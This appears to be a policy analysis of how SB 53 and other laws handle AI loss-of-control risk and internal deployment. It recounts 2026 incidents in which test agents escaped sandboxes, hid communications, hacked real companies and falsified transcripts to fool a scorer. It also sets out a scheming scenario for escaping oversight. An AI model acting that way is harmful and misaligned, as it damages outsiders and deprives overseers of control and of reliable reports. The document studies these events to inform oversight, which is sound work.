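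### What ARI found missing from SB 53

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group known as ARI, published *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* in November 2025, less than two months after Newsom signed the law. It calls SB 53 a good first step for transparency but says that it lacks four things:

- a systematic way to verify that companies keep their promises, so that enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the Attorney General's suspicions
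- a minimum standard for those promises
- a way to update the rules without new legislation
- an emergency power for use when a catastrophe is happening or about to happen.

ARI's most damaging point about loss of control is that SB 53 doesn't require a company to reduce a catastrophic risk once it has found one. Suppose the engineers had tested the overnight agent, concluded that it would probably escape and recorded this honestly. If the company had promised nothing for that situation in its framework, it could keep running the agent without breaking SB 53. It could also drop an inconvenient promise by publishing a new version of the framework with a justification.

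ARI was judging SB 53 as a model for Congress, so some of its criticism is weaker when applied to California. ARI accepts that active state legislatures can probably update their laws when needed, while amending a federal law can take years. Illinois has since addressed the complaint about verification by requiring a yearly audit. But the final version of New York's RAISE Act dropped a standard that ARI had praised, which barred the release of models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks.

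ARI also wants to give a federal agency the authority to adjust which models and incidents a law covers. This would partly address Ball's worry that thresholds will become outdated, but not his worry that interest groups would use an oversight body for their own ends.

### Whether ordinary regulation can still work

Adding the missing clauses may not be enough if AI changes how regulation works. Hadfield, of Johns Hopkins University, argues that AI will change it if the technology develops as the people building and funding it expect.

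Ordinary regulation tells a company what to do and penalizes it for not doing so. To write such a rule, officials need to understand the product and have a reliable way to judge whether it is safe. Drug regulators can use the established science of clinical trials. But nobody can yet fully explain how frontier models work or predict what they will be able to do, and methods for testing them change constantly. Governments therefore leave the technical details to industry, and private companies end up deciding how much risk the public should bear.

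AI agents create another problem for the courts, because a plaintiff has to identify someone to sue. If an agent spends days signing contracts and making payments on its own, the people it harms may not be able to find out who deployed it.

Hadfield proposes new legal institutions as remedies. One is a national registry in which developers would confidentially tell the government about a model's size, training data, test results and known risks, far more than the New York and Illinois registers require. A model wouldn't have to meet any safety standard to be registered. But commercial buyers would have to check that it was registered, much as employers check that a new employee may legally work, so the government could quickly halt its deployment by suspending its registration, which she calls an "off-switch". She would also register agents, so that courts could trace each one to somebody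 responsible.

Another remedy is a market in regulation. The government would set outcomes, such as a maximum level of risk, and license competing private firms to work out the technical requirements. Every AI developer covered by the scheme would have to hire one of these firms, and a firm that failed to achieve the outcomes could lose its licence. California's independent verification organizations are similar, except that developers don't have to use them.

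The off-switch may fail to stop a loss of control because it works through buyers. A company running its own model has no buyer, so suspending the registration wouldn't have stopped the overnight agent. Hadfield leaves open whether purely internal use should require a registration check. She also treats uncontrollable AI as a question on which leading scientists disagree.

Ball has a similar expectation. He told 80,000 Hours that advanced AI will change the practice of government itself, so he would wait to see what new institutions become possible rather than extend the old ones to cover AI. Hadfield, by contrast, would build the registry now, because governments need the information in it to settle the argument about risk.

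### Where safety researchers divide

Researchers who accept the four premises still disagree about the remedy, and much depends on which premise worries them most.

Some see missing evidence as the main problem and would repair the reporting laws. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* calls for a minimum standard of disclosure about AI agents inside companies, so that governments can prepare for incidents and intervene in them. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies three methods of hazard analysis to AI agents and finds that a one-off assessment can miss dangers that come from the way people and an agent interact. It therefore recommends ongoing disclosure of operational data, which could go in confidence to a national AI safety institute. In the overnight example, a useful figure might be how often agents tried to change monitoring software, since a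 rise in attempts could have warned the engineers before the escape.

Other researchers want companies' reports to be checked. Brundage and colleagues want outside auditors to verify safety claims throughout development and deployment, using secure access to non-public information. In a letter to the Senate on September 16, 2026, ARI and 19 other organizations, including the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, asked for mandatory, independent audits. They also wanted more examination of models before deployment, "both internally and externally", and binding safety standards set by the government. They wrote that companies had not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents involving unreleased models.

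An audit can find a dangerous model without stopping it, and a third group wants officials to have the power to stop such models. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* proposes that regulators test models and pause those that cross defined thresholds. But regulators would step in only when a developer wanted to release a model broadly, which leaves developers free to experiment but also leaves internal deployment uncovered.

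VandeHei and Allen report that on November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested broader rules, including a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one and government authority to block training or releases. The leading companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September, but Amodei wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", since large companies can absorb fixed costs that small ones can't. That objection is much weaker if the rules apply only to large developers, as most of SB 53's duties do.

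Christiano would go further and stop training bigger models for now, because "our brakes are not good enough". According to Gibbs, he told his Toronto audience that a system resisting control could recruit human allies and create confusion about whether the problem was the AI, the government or the company. A power to shut models down could therefore fail if officials used it late. To use it early, they would need the information that better reporting and audits provide, so the three remedies depend on one another more than the division among researchers suggests.

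### Does the argument assume the danger?

The light-touch advocates' sharpest reply is that the argument assumes the danger the law is supposed to prevent. Its premises describe what would follow if AI systems could escape and resist correction, but don't show that they will. A reader of Ball's newsletter, Hyperdimensional, raised the same objection to a plan for government review before release, calling it "regulating in advance of harm it presumes". Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026) adds that once people treat AI as a single object, rather than as layers that need different rules, any risk can justify sweeping oversight.

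Ball has given reasons to doubt the danger itself. Answering a question from Congressman Beyer in his newsletter, he wrote that work on alignment had made more progress than many researchers expected a decade ago. He also thinks businesses will guard their data, which lets people limit the information any one agent has. And he believes the practical returns to greater intelligence are very high but not infinite.

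*The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer 2026, written with Nobel Suhendra) goes further and argues that the idea of rogue AI is contradictory. In its view, a truly general intelligence would question an absurd instruction, so a system that pursues one blindly has shown the limits of its intelligence.

But safety researchers' case doesn't depend on AI being all-powerful or wise. *What if superintelligence is just weak*, a forum post answering an earlier essay by Ball, argues that a system only has to be better than humans to be dangerous. Archer's point also doesn't solve the practical problem, since the overnight agent never questioned its instructions and its engineers still couldn't find the copies.

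The researchers can answer the charge of circularity by saying that their argument is conditional. It requires only a real chance of irreversible harm, and the developers hold much of the evidence about how large that chance is. Demanding proof before making any rule puts the burden on people who can't see inside the companies. After the incidents of 2026, the danger is also no longer purely an assumption, though people dispute what those incidents mean. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, report that the safety community has largely treated them as a crisis for alignment, and offer a middle ground between that view and the cybersecurity community's.

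This answer is convincing for disclosure and audits, which would help show whether the danger is real and do relatively little harm if it isn't. It is less convincing for giving governments the power to block models, because blocking a safe model denies people its benefits. Those who want that power therefore need to show more than that loss of control is possible.

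## The July 2026 escapes and what had to be reported

SB 53 had been in force for six months when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The break-in was an early test of whether the state would learn of such an event through the law's reporting rules.

### How the break-in came to light

OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. It ran them as agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access, and turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking so that the test would show their full ability. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent must break into flawed software and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. Some of the tasks are unintentionally impossible, and OpenAI later found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898.

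Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. They got onto the internet through a previously unknown flaw in a service that supplied the sandbox with software, and went to Hugging Face for anything that might help. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, carried out the investigation with Redwood Research, another research group. An internal model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the hacking. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers commercially, also took part. Greenblatt (2026), an investigator who summarized the findings under the same title, puts its share at roughly 5%.

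The dates come from OpenAI's technical report of August 26 and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A security alert leads staff to a test run in which agents are using the board; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
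| July 5–7 | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have gained administrator access to the software service, makes repairs and resumes hacking tests |
| July 8 | Agents build a new message board and reach the internet again |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion and says it has told law enforcement, but doesn't know whose model was responsible |
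| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19 | An alert flags unusual activity inside OpenAI's own network |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face's record of the attack contains more than 17,000 events. The agents ran code on 41 of its production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained some internal data. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the public models it hosts. METR counted about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another but exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They also used accounts on four other companies' services.

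Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, when its monitoring system, which uses AI to sort security signals, flagged the attack. Its staff removed the intruder without knowing where it came from. OpenAI discovered its own role nine days after the attack began, and only because agents had since broken into OpenAI's network and set off an alert. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials.

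IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* calls the incident the first known case in which an AI system, acting outside its developer's intentions, picked a target by itself, though there may have been earlier ones.

### Anthropic's review and later disclosures

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic began the search on July 23, stopped all its hacking tests the same day, and had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs by the next day. It notified the affected organizations on July 27 and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on July 30.

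In all three cases Anthropic had told its Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. But the outside company that built the tests had left the connection open, because of a misunderstanding between the two firms. The models therefore didn't have to break out of anything. They did break into real organizations:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs it recognized that the system was real, and in none did it stop for that reason.
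- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package on a public registry. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Neither of the two organizations that Anthropic had managed to reach by July 30 had noticed anything.

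Anthropic said at first that these cases were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but it has since partly withdrawn that judgement. In a later assessment, it wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's statements about them. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript, with clearer evidence that the environment was real. The model mostly kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it kept going in most reruns.

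The same assessment disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which the July search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

On July 20, the day before the Hugging Face announcement, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused a different unreleased model after it escaped a sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute reported on August 4 that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions online during one of its tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access for that test, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). On September 5, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring and used it to pass messages to one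 another. Outside researchers found the posts, which numbered roughly 18,000 over two months according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

### Whether California law required a report

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) compares the Hugging Face break-in with the four kinds of critical safety incident in state law and concludes that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it. Only California's law was in force at the time.

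Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face and the financial damage was limited, so the incident was not one of the three kinds of reportable incident that require actual harm. OpenAI could have been required to report it only under the fourth kind, which concerns deception. An incident must meet three conditions to qualify as that kind.

This reporting criterion requires that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert its controls or monitoring. The agents subverted OpenAI's controls, but they did so by exploiting software flaws. Arnold and Llerena wrote in July that the events could be read as agents using every available means to solve a task. Public accounts at the time didn't show whether the agents had tried to hide anything.

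The August investigation makes it easier to argue that the agents were deceptive. METR found that agents had researched ways to falsify the transcripts of their own runs and worked out how to appear to run one command while running another. About 7% of the transcripts it examined contained such falsified entries, all small in scale. But the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, and Greenblatt reports that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. A lawyer would have to decide whether deceiving a scoring program subverts the developer's "controls or monitoring". It might, because investigators use the same kind of transcript to learn what an agent did, but SB 53 doesn't settle the question.

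The deception must also have occurred outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concluded that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and the wording supports their reading. The exclusion covers tests designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception, whereas OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking of an assigned target in a closed environment.

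The hardest condition to meet is that the incident "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena consider a break-in with little monetary loss too remote from the mass casualties or billion-dollar damage the statute addresses. They accept that an AI that is better at hacking could do more harm, but most improvements in AI increase the potential for harm. If that were enough to meet the condition, almost any capable new model could count as an incident.

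There is also a reasonable case that the incident showed a material increase in risk. SB 53 lists cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade their developer's control, among the ways a catastrophe could happen, and the agents did both. OpenAI has called the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that agents can now take dangerous actions that no human directed. Having said this publicly, the company would find it hard to tell the Attorney General that the incident showed no such increase.

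Even if the law applied, the report might have been of little use. A developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it, so if OpenAI discovered this one on July 20, it had until August 4, two weeks after it had disclosed the incident publicly. If the events of late June already qualified, the deadline would have been July 12, during the attack.

Anthropic's incidents seem even less likely to be reportable under SB 53. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence or evade oversight, so even the incident with the malicious package would probably not meet the deception condition. The law's reporting rules seem not to cover a model that attacks a real company if it injures nobody and doesn't hide the attack from its developer.

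### The European duty to report

The European Union's AI Act has a broader reporting duty. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* sets out the wording and notes that the Commission has published a template for these reports. OpenAI has also signed a code of practice that, according to TNW, allows five days for reporting cybersecurity breaches and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, so an incident can be reportable even if nobody died. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying incomplete information.

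A Commission official told reporters on July 31 that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed the Commission of their incidents before the incidents became public, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*.

It is less clear that the law required them to do so. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters argues that it probably did not, because the Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market and its reporting duty covers models already there. The model that did most of the hacking was never meant for sale. But GPT-5.6 agents also ran code on a Hugging Face server and copied some private data. If GPT-5.6 was on the European market at the time, the AI Office could argue that the reporting duty covered that model's part in the attack.

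The wiki case has produced a formal report, though a Commission spokesperson wouldn't say when OpenAI had sent it, and nobody has explained which obligation it was meant to satisfy. Unlike California's law, European law can apply before anyone is injured, and its penalties are large enough to matter to a big developer. But it has much the same difficulty with models that a company is still testing. The companies may have contacted the Commission early because fines were about to become possible, whether or not the law required it.

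### Proposed repairs

Arnold and Llerena's main complaint is that the state laws require companies to judge an incident too early. A company must decide whether the incident involved deception, or showed a greater risk of catastrophe, before it knows whether it has to report anything. Often this becomes clear only after an investigation, and officials need the report to begin investigating.

They would have companies report incidents before anyone is harmed. Loss of control, theft of a model's weights and deception would always count. Other incidents would count if the information was likely to change what officials or the public understand about the risks. Examples are unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security measures. Legislators could keep the present narrow categories for more burdensome disclosures.

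Reporting would also cover models that the public can't use, and much of it would follow a regular schedule rather than release dates. Arnold and Llerena also want minimum standards for risk assessments. If a company has to report only what its assessments find, it can reduce its obligations by assessing less.

State laws require little more than the date of an incident and a short summary. Arnold and Llerena propose letting agencies set rules for what a report must contain and investigate when a report leaves too much out. In the Hugging Face case, officials might have asked how hard the sandbox was to escape, whether OpenAI had seen anything similar, how long it took to detect the breach, and what would have to change before testing resumed. OpenAI answered many of these questions in August, five weeks after its first announcement.

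Agencies would then pass the information to people who can use it. Some state laws restrict the sharing of companies' assessments of internal use, even though the federal government is usually better equipped to handle a national security threat. Arnold and Llerena would also have agencies share selected information with close allies and, where appropriate, warn the public and vulnerable companies of dangers. To limit the burden of reporting, they would accept a brief notice first and a full report after the emergency, protect trade secrets, and let companies combine or anonymize some reports.

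By June 27, OpenAI's staff had traced suspicious activity to agents that were communicating without permission and probing the company's network. No outsider had been hurt, but a security measure had clearly failed, and under the proposed rules that could have been enough to require a report two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. However, someone at OpenAI would first have had to recognize how important this was. The on-call staff saw no need to stop the run, and the company says the leaders who handled the July outage didn't understand what the message board meant.

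A company also can't report incidents it hasn't noticed. Anthropic didn't find its January case until August, and outsiders found the wiki. Reporting rules therefore need to include some duty to monitor. OpenAI had a system for monitoring its models' written reasoning but wasn't running it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

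The opposite danger is too many reports. The first stage of Anthropic's large scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for a closer look, and the company ended up with four incidents. A state office that asked for everything "unexpected" could easily miss an important report. Arnold and Llerena propose letting an agency narrow the reporting categories as it learns which events are important. Ball worries that interest groups will capture an oversight body. That worry applies to any such power, but interest groups would gain little from capturing a body whose power was limited to incident reports.

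### Whether voluntary disclosure was enough

Defenders of the current rules can point out that the public learned all this even though SB 53 may not have required a report. OpenAI disclosed its role within a day of discovering it. It later published a 37-page technical post-mortem, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). It also gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 transcripts. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, praised OpenAI's cooperation.

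But OpenAI had little chance of keeping the matter quiet. In *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives the company some credit for speed but notes that Hugging Face had already reported the hack to the authorities. OpenAI was slower when no victim had come forward. Its leaders knew about the German wiki for weeks before the company said anything, according to Reuters reporting cited by TNW. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI attributed the delay to the lack of an established industry standard for disclosing such behaviour.

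Anthropic's conduct is better evidence for the voluntary approach. The organizations it had reached hadn't noticed the attacks, so it could have said nothing, but it published within a week of finding them. It also later corrected its account in a way that made its models look worse. But one company's conduct doesn't show what the others would do. KQED found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have disclosed containment failures. The rest may have had none, or may not have disclosed them. Arnold and Llerena add that a company that volunteers information attracts more scrutiny than one that keeps quiet.

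Voluntary disclosure also lets the company decide what to disclose and when. In its July 21 statement, OpenAI (2026) said that its own security team had discovered the anomalous activity. The statement didn't mention the sighting in May or the decision to let a run continue in June, both of which became public in August. OpenAI set the dates that METR could examine and could redact non-public information, although METR says that, except where it noted otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions was removed. METR acknowledges that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some judgement calls in drafting, but it stands by its findings.

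Representative Casar asked Anthropic how many times in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorized container, and whether the company had told any government body. Anthropic responded on August 24, and Casar wrote back that the response had not addressed the question.

### A containment failure or a wayward model

Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argues that OpenAI turned off its own safeguards, set up its sandbox badly and exposed another firm to harm, then described the result in a way that advertised how powerful its models were. She rejects the idea that the models "went rogue" and quotes Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits, who called the incident "a containment failure with the safeties turned off." She fears that legislators who accept OpenAI's version will pass laws requiring kill switches when they should be regulating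 careless companies.

Much of what came out in August supports her. OpenAI had warnings in May and June. Its usual monitoring wasn't running. The company also found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure on this test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT.

Klonick's account explains how the agents got out better than it explains what they did next. OpenAI's records show that some agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorized and then continued. Others refused to take part, so the attack wasn't an automatic result of the security holes. OpenAI had also closed some of the holes and wiped the message board in early July, but the agents rebuilt it within days by a different method. Küsters concludes that patching a particular flaw is no longer enough if a system can find another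 way back. Anthropic first adopted a version of Klonick's explanation for its own models, but changed its mind after finding evidence of recklessness that a misconfigured network couldn't account for.

The incident is a borderline case of loss of control. OpenAI had the power to stop its agents throughout, but for nine days it didn't know that an attack was under way. Within hours of understanding what was happening, its staff removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created, although the company didn't halt all work with the research model until July 25.

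The case for reporting laws depends less on this dispute than one might think from the argument over kill switches, because a legislator who thinks OpenAI was merely careless has as much reason to ask for a report as one who fears its models. Klonick also wants mandatory incident reporting, independent audits of containment, liability for harm to third parties and security standards for internal tests. She notes that most existing and proposed rules don't cover internal deployments.

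### What is still unknown

The agents were active in OpenAI's network until July 19, but METR's investigation covered events only up to July 13. Records from the remaining six days could show whether agents with administrator access tried to hide from the company's staff. If they did, the deception condition in SB 53 would be much easier to meet, and Klonick's reading would be harder to defend.

It would also help to know how often the same models attack outsiders with their normal safeguards on. OpenAI's hundredfold reduction comes from its own test and could still leave some attacks. If independent testers found almost none, that would suggest the failure lay mainly in the set-up. If they kept finding attacks in a small share of runs, the models themselves would be a problem that better sandboxes could contain but not fix.

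OpenAI is still reviewing how it handled the early warnings and hasn't said who knew what in May and June. It also isn't publicly known whether the company filed a report with California's Office of Emergency Services. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but the company didn't respond to KQED's request for comment. If OpenAI did file, then at least one large developer reads the law more broadly than Arnold and Llerena do, and if it didn't, the Attorney General could test their reading in court.

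## Models used inside the company before release

OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the hacking in July 2026. Companies often use frontier models internally for weeks or months before releasing them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety lab Apollo Research, collects the few known examples. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and an Anthropic employee has said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out. More recently, Anthropic used Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking skills, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues).

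### Why internal use can be riskier than release

Developers train public models to refuse harmful requests and add filters and usage limits. Their own researchers often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. This is fairly reasonable as far as misuse is concerned, because the company knows its employees and few of them want to do harm, such as by making a nerve agent.

The risk of losing control of a model depends largely on what it can access. An internal research agent may be able to edit the company's software, start training runs and direct other AI systems, while a public chatbot can't run code on its developer's servers. Stix and colleagues think it plausible that some agents will have permission to change the software that monitors them, or the training of their successors. They had no public evidence of how much access companies gave. Later in 2025, though, Anthropic's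 chief executive said that AI was writing about 90% of the company's code.

Outsiders also can't notice problems with a model that only employees can use. After a release, users complain, researchers probe the model and rivals test it. Companies also have less reason to invest in internal safeguards, since customers don't see the failures and safeguards often make a model less capable. METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) that developers should therefore test for dangerous capabilities earlier, not only when a release is near.

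Internal use has one advantage for control: the model runs on the company's own machines, so the company can record everything it does and switch it off without recalling anything from customers. But this only helps if someone is monitoring the model, and OpenAI wasn't running its usual monitoring on the July tests.

### How a company could lose control without noticing

Stix and colleagues describe how a "scheming" system, meaning one that covertly pursues misaligned goals, might escape control from inside a company:

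1. The company gives an AI system the broad task of improving AI research. The system cuts training costs to a third, so the developers give it larger projects, more computing power and more freedom.
2. It runs into obstacles, such as ethics reviews, legal checks and employees who want to change its objective.
3. It concludes that it needs more resources, that human oversight is in the way, and that it must protect its objective from interference.
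4. Whenever it gets round a rule and finishes its work sooner, training rewards the result. Evasion becomes a habit, and the pursuit of resources may eventually displace the original task.
5. It hides all this from the developers while it gains influence over data centres, other agents and its own successors. It might even run secret research into copying itself out of the company.
6. By the time anyone finds out, millions of copies may be at work across the company and its partners, and the developers may be unable to regain control.

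The process could also be fast. Stix and colleagues start from an estimate that AI algorithms improve threefold a year, meaning the same performance takes a third of the computing power after a year. If AI researchers raised the rate to ninefold, a year's progress would take six months, because two threefold improvements make a ninefold one. Staff would then have less time to examine each model before a better one replaced it.

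Companies routinely give a successful system more work and more freedom. It is less certain that training would keep rewarding evasion without anyone noticing. In April 2025, the only evidence Stix and colleagues could cite was clumsy scheming in controlled experiments. The evidence is now stronger. In early 2026, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. That still falls far short of millions of copies controlling a company.

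Apollo's report proposes five layers of protection, on the assumption that each will miss something another can catch. Before using a model internally, a company would test it for scheming and have controls ready. It would also write rules on who may use the model and for what. A dedicated team and an oversight board would supervise internal deployment and enforce those rules. The company would share the model's capabilities and test results with selected staff and government agencies before the model started work. It would also agree on emergency plans with the government in case the other layers failed.

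The second and third layers would help most at the start of the scenario, when the developers are deciding how much freedom to give the system. Testing is less dependable, because a scheming system would try to pass the tests. Stix and colleagues addressed all five proposals to companies, which could ignore them.

### Three gaps in the law

In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) examined whether the law covers models used inside a company before release. They compared SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, the EU's AI Act with its code of practice, and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (AIREA), a federal bill introduced by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal. They found three gaps common to all four.

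One problem is unclear scope. Product laws assume that a company develops something and then sells it, but a model that writes its developer's training code is both a research project and a working tool. AIREA is the clearest example. It would require developers to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, but it defines deployment as release outside the developer's custody, so its ban on deploying a model without complying would have no effect on a model used only inside the company.

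The laws also leave a gap by relying on occasional checks of systems that keep changing. Customers want stable versions of a product, but inside a company, engineers can retrain a model every week, connect it to new systems and make variants for different jobs. A check at fixed intervals soon goes out of date. A rule that requires a new check after a "material" change leaves the company to decide what is material, and many small changes can add up to a large one.

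The last gap concerns information that only the company holds. A regulator can't ask about a model it doesn't know exists. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where inspectors work on site, and with medicine, where companies submit their trial plans before testing a drug on people.

| | Does it cover internal use? | Does it keep up with changes? | What do officials learn? |
|---|---|---|---|
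| EU AI Act and code | Probably, with an exception for purely scientific research | Requires a new assessment after material changes, which the company identifies | A high-level safety framework and serious incidents; detailed model reports only for models on the market |
| SB 53 | Yes, but "extensively" has no definition | Quarterly summaries and a yearly self-review | Summaries without the underlying data, plus incident and employee reports |
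| RAISE Act | Yes, with the same undefined word, for models with a link to New York | Same as SB 53 | Similar summaries and incident reports; a register of companies but not of their internal models |
| AIREA (bill) | Yes on paper, but enforcement begins at release | Yearly updates to Congress | Code, data and weights, if officials know whom to ask |

Kwon and Casper found no mechanism in California's or New York's law for independently verifying what a company reports. Illinois passed its law after their study, and the yearly audits it requires will verify some of this information starting in 2028.

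### What SB 53 requires for internal use

SB 53 covers models that stay inside the company. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes harm from a model's development, storage and use as well as its release. Large developers submit regular summaries of their internal-use assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) through a confidential portal, which is linked from the agency's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page.

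Under the enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), Cal OES must review developers' incident reports but is not required to review these summaries. Its yearly public report must cover incidents but need not otherwise mention internal use. The clause that lets it pass reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government covers only incident reports and reports from employees.

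The public would have learned more from an earlier version of the bill. The August outline of the bill in Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025) still has a subsection called "Internal use assessment publication". Legislators had dropped publication from the bill by early September, although the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that month that the most serious risks may emerge "well before deployment".

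A developer's framework must cover how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model or "use it extensively internally". Kwon and Casper point out that "extensively", which is undefined, could refer to how long the company uses the model, how much, how many other systems it connects to, or how far employees rely on its work. They apply this threshold too broadly when they treat it as a condition for internal-use duties in general, because the quarterly summaries have no such condition.

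But this is the clause that calls for a review when a company decides to rely on a model. A developer could define extensive use as use by more than half its staff. A single agent with permission to change the company's monitoring software then wouldn't count, although it might be more dangerous than a model that helps a thousand employees with their emails. The overnight agent, which ran for a few hours, probably wouldn't count either.

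### Europe's "own use" rule

The EU's AI Act applies when a company places an AI system on the market or puts it into service, and its definition of "putting into service" includes supply "for own use". Kwon and Casper read this as covering a system that a company runs for itself in the EU. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper argue that this exemption doesn't cover a model used to speed up commercial AI development.

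General-purpose models are a harder case because the Act's scope clause mentions them only in connection with placing them on the market. Under a recital, an explanatory passage that guides how courts read the law, a model should count as placed on the market if its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Companies nearly always connect internal models to tools and servers, so most working models would come under the Act. The argument is weaker for a model that a company is only testing, as OpenAI was in July 2026.

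*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* is more cautious, noting that the Act doesn't explicitly state whether it covers internal use. Kwon and Casper also expect European officials to receive only a general description of safety processes for models that stay internal, because the code ties detailed model reports to market placement. But if the recital counts those models as placed on the market, companies arguably owe detailed reports on them too. Europe's wording is therefore broader than California's but less certain to apply.

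### One quarter in the life of an unreleased model

Suppose a large developer in California finishes a model in early January and never releases it. The model writes most of the code for the company's next training run, and every Monday engineers retrain it on the previous week's work.

The company tests the model in the first week and finds the risk acceptable. It considers the planned use extensive, so it reviews the results as its framework describes. It doesn't have to publish a transparency report, because no customer will get the model. It could even give an outside tester access to the model without publishing one, since SB 53 doesn't count access mainly for evaluation as deployment.

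In its framework, the company has promised a new assessment if any single update raises the model's score on a test of autonomous work by 10 points. By the end of March, the model has gained 24 points over 12 retrainings, but each added only 2, so no new assessment is required. SB 53 would also have allowed the company to promise to compare each version with the last one it assessed, which would have required a new assessment after the fifth retraining.

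In late February, the engineers get tired of approving every experiment and let the model start training runs by itself. SB 53 doesn't require the company to tell anyone. The company must explain in its framework how it decides that it has "substantially modified" a model, but the resulting disclosures accompany a release, so they don't apply here.

At the end of March, the company sends Cal OES a summary of its only assessment, from January. The summary is accurate, but it describes a model that is 12 versions old and couldn't start training runs. SB 53 gives Cal OES no way to check the summary against the test data, and the company probably hasn't broken any rule.

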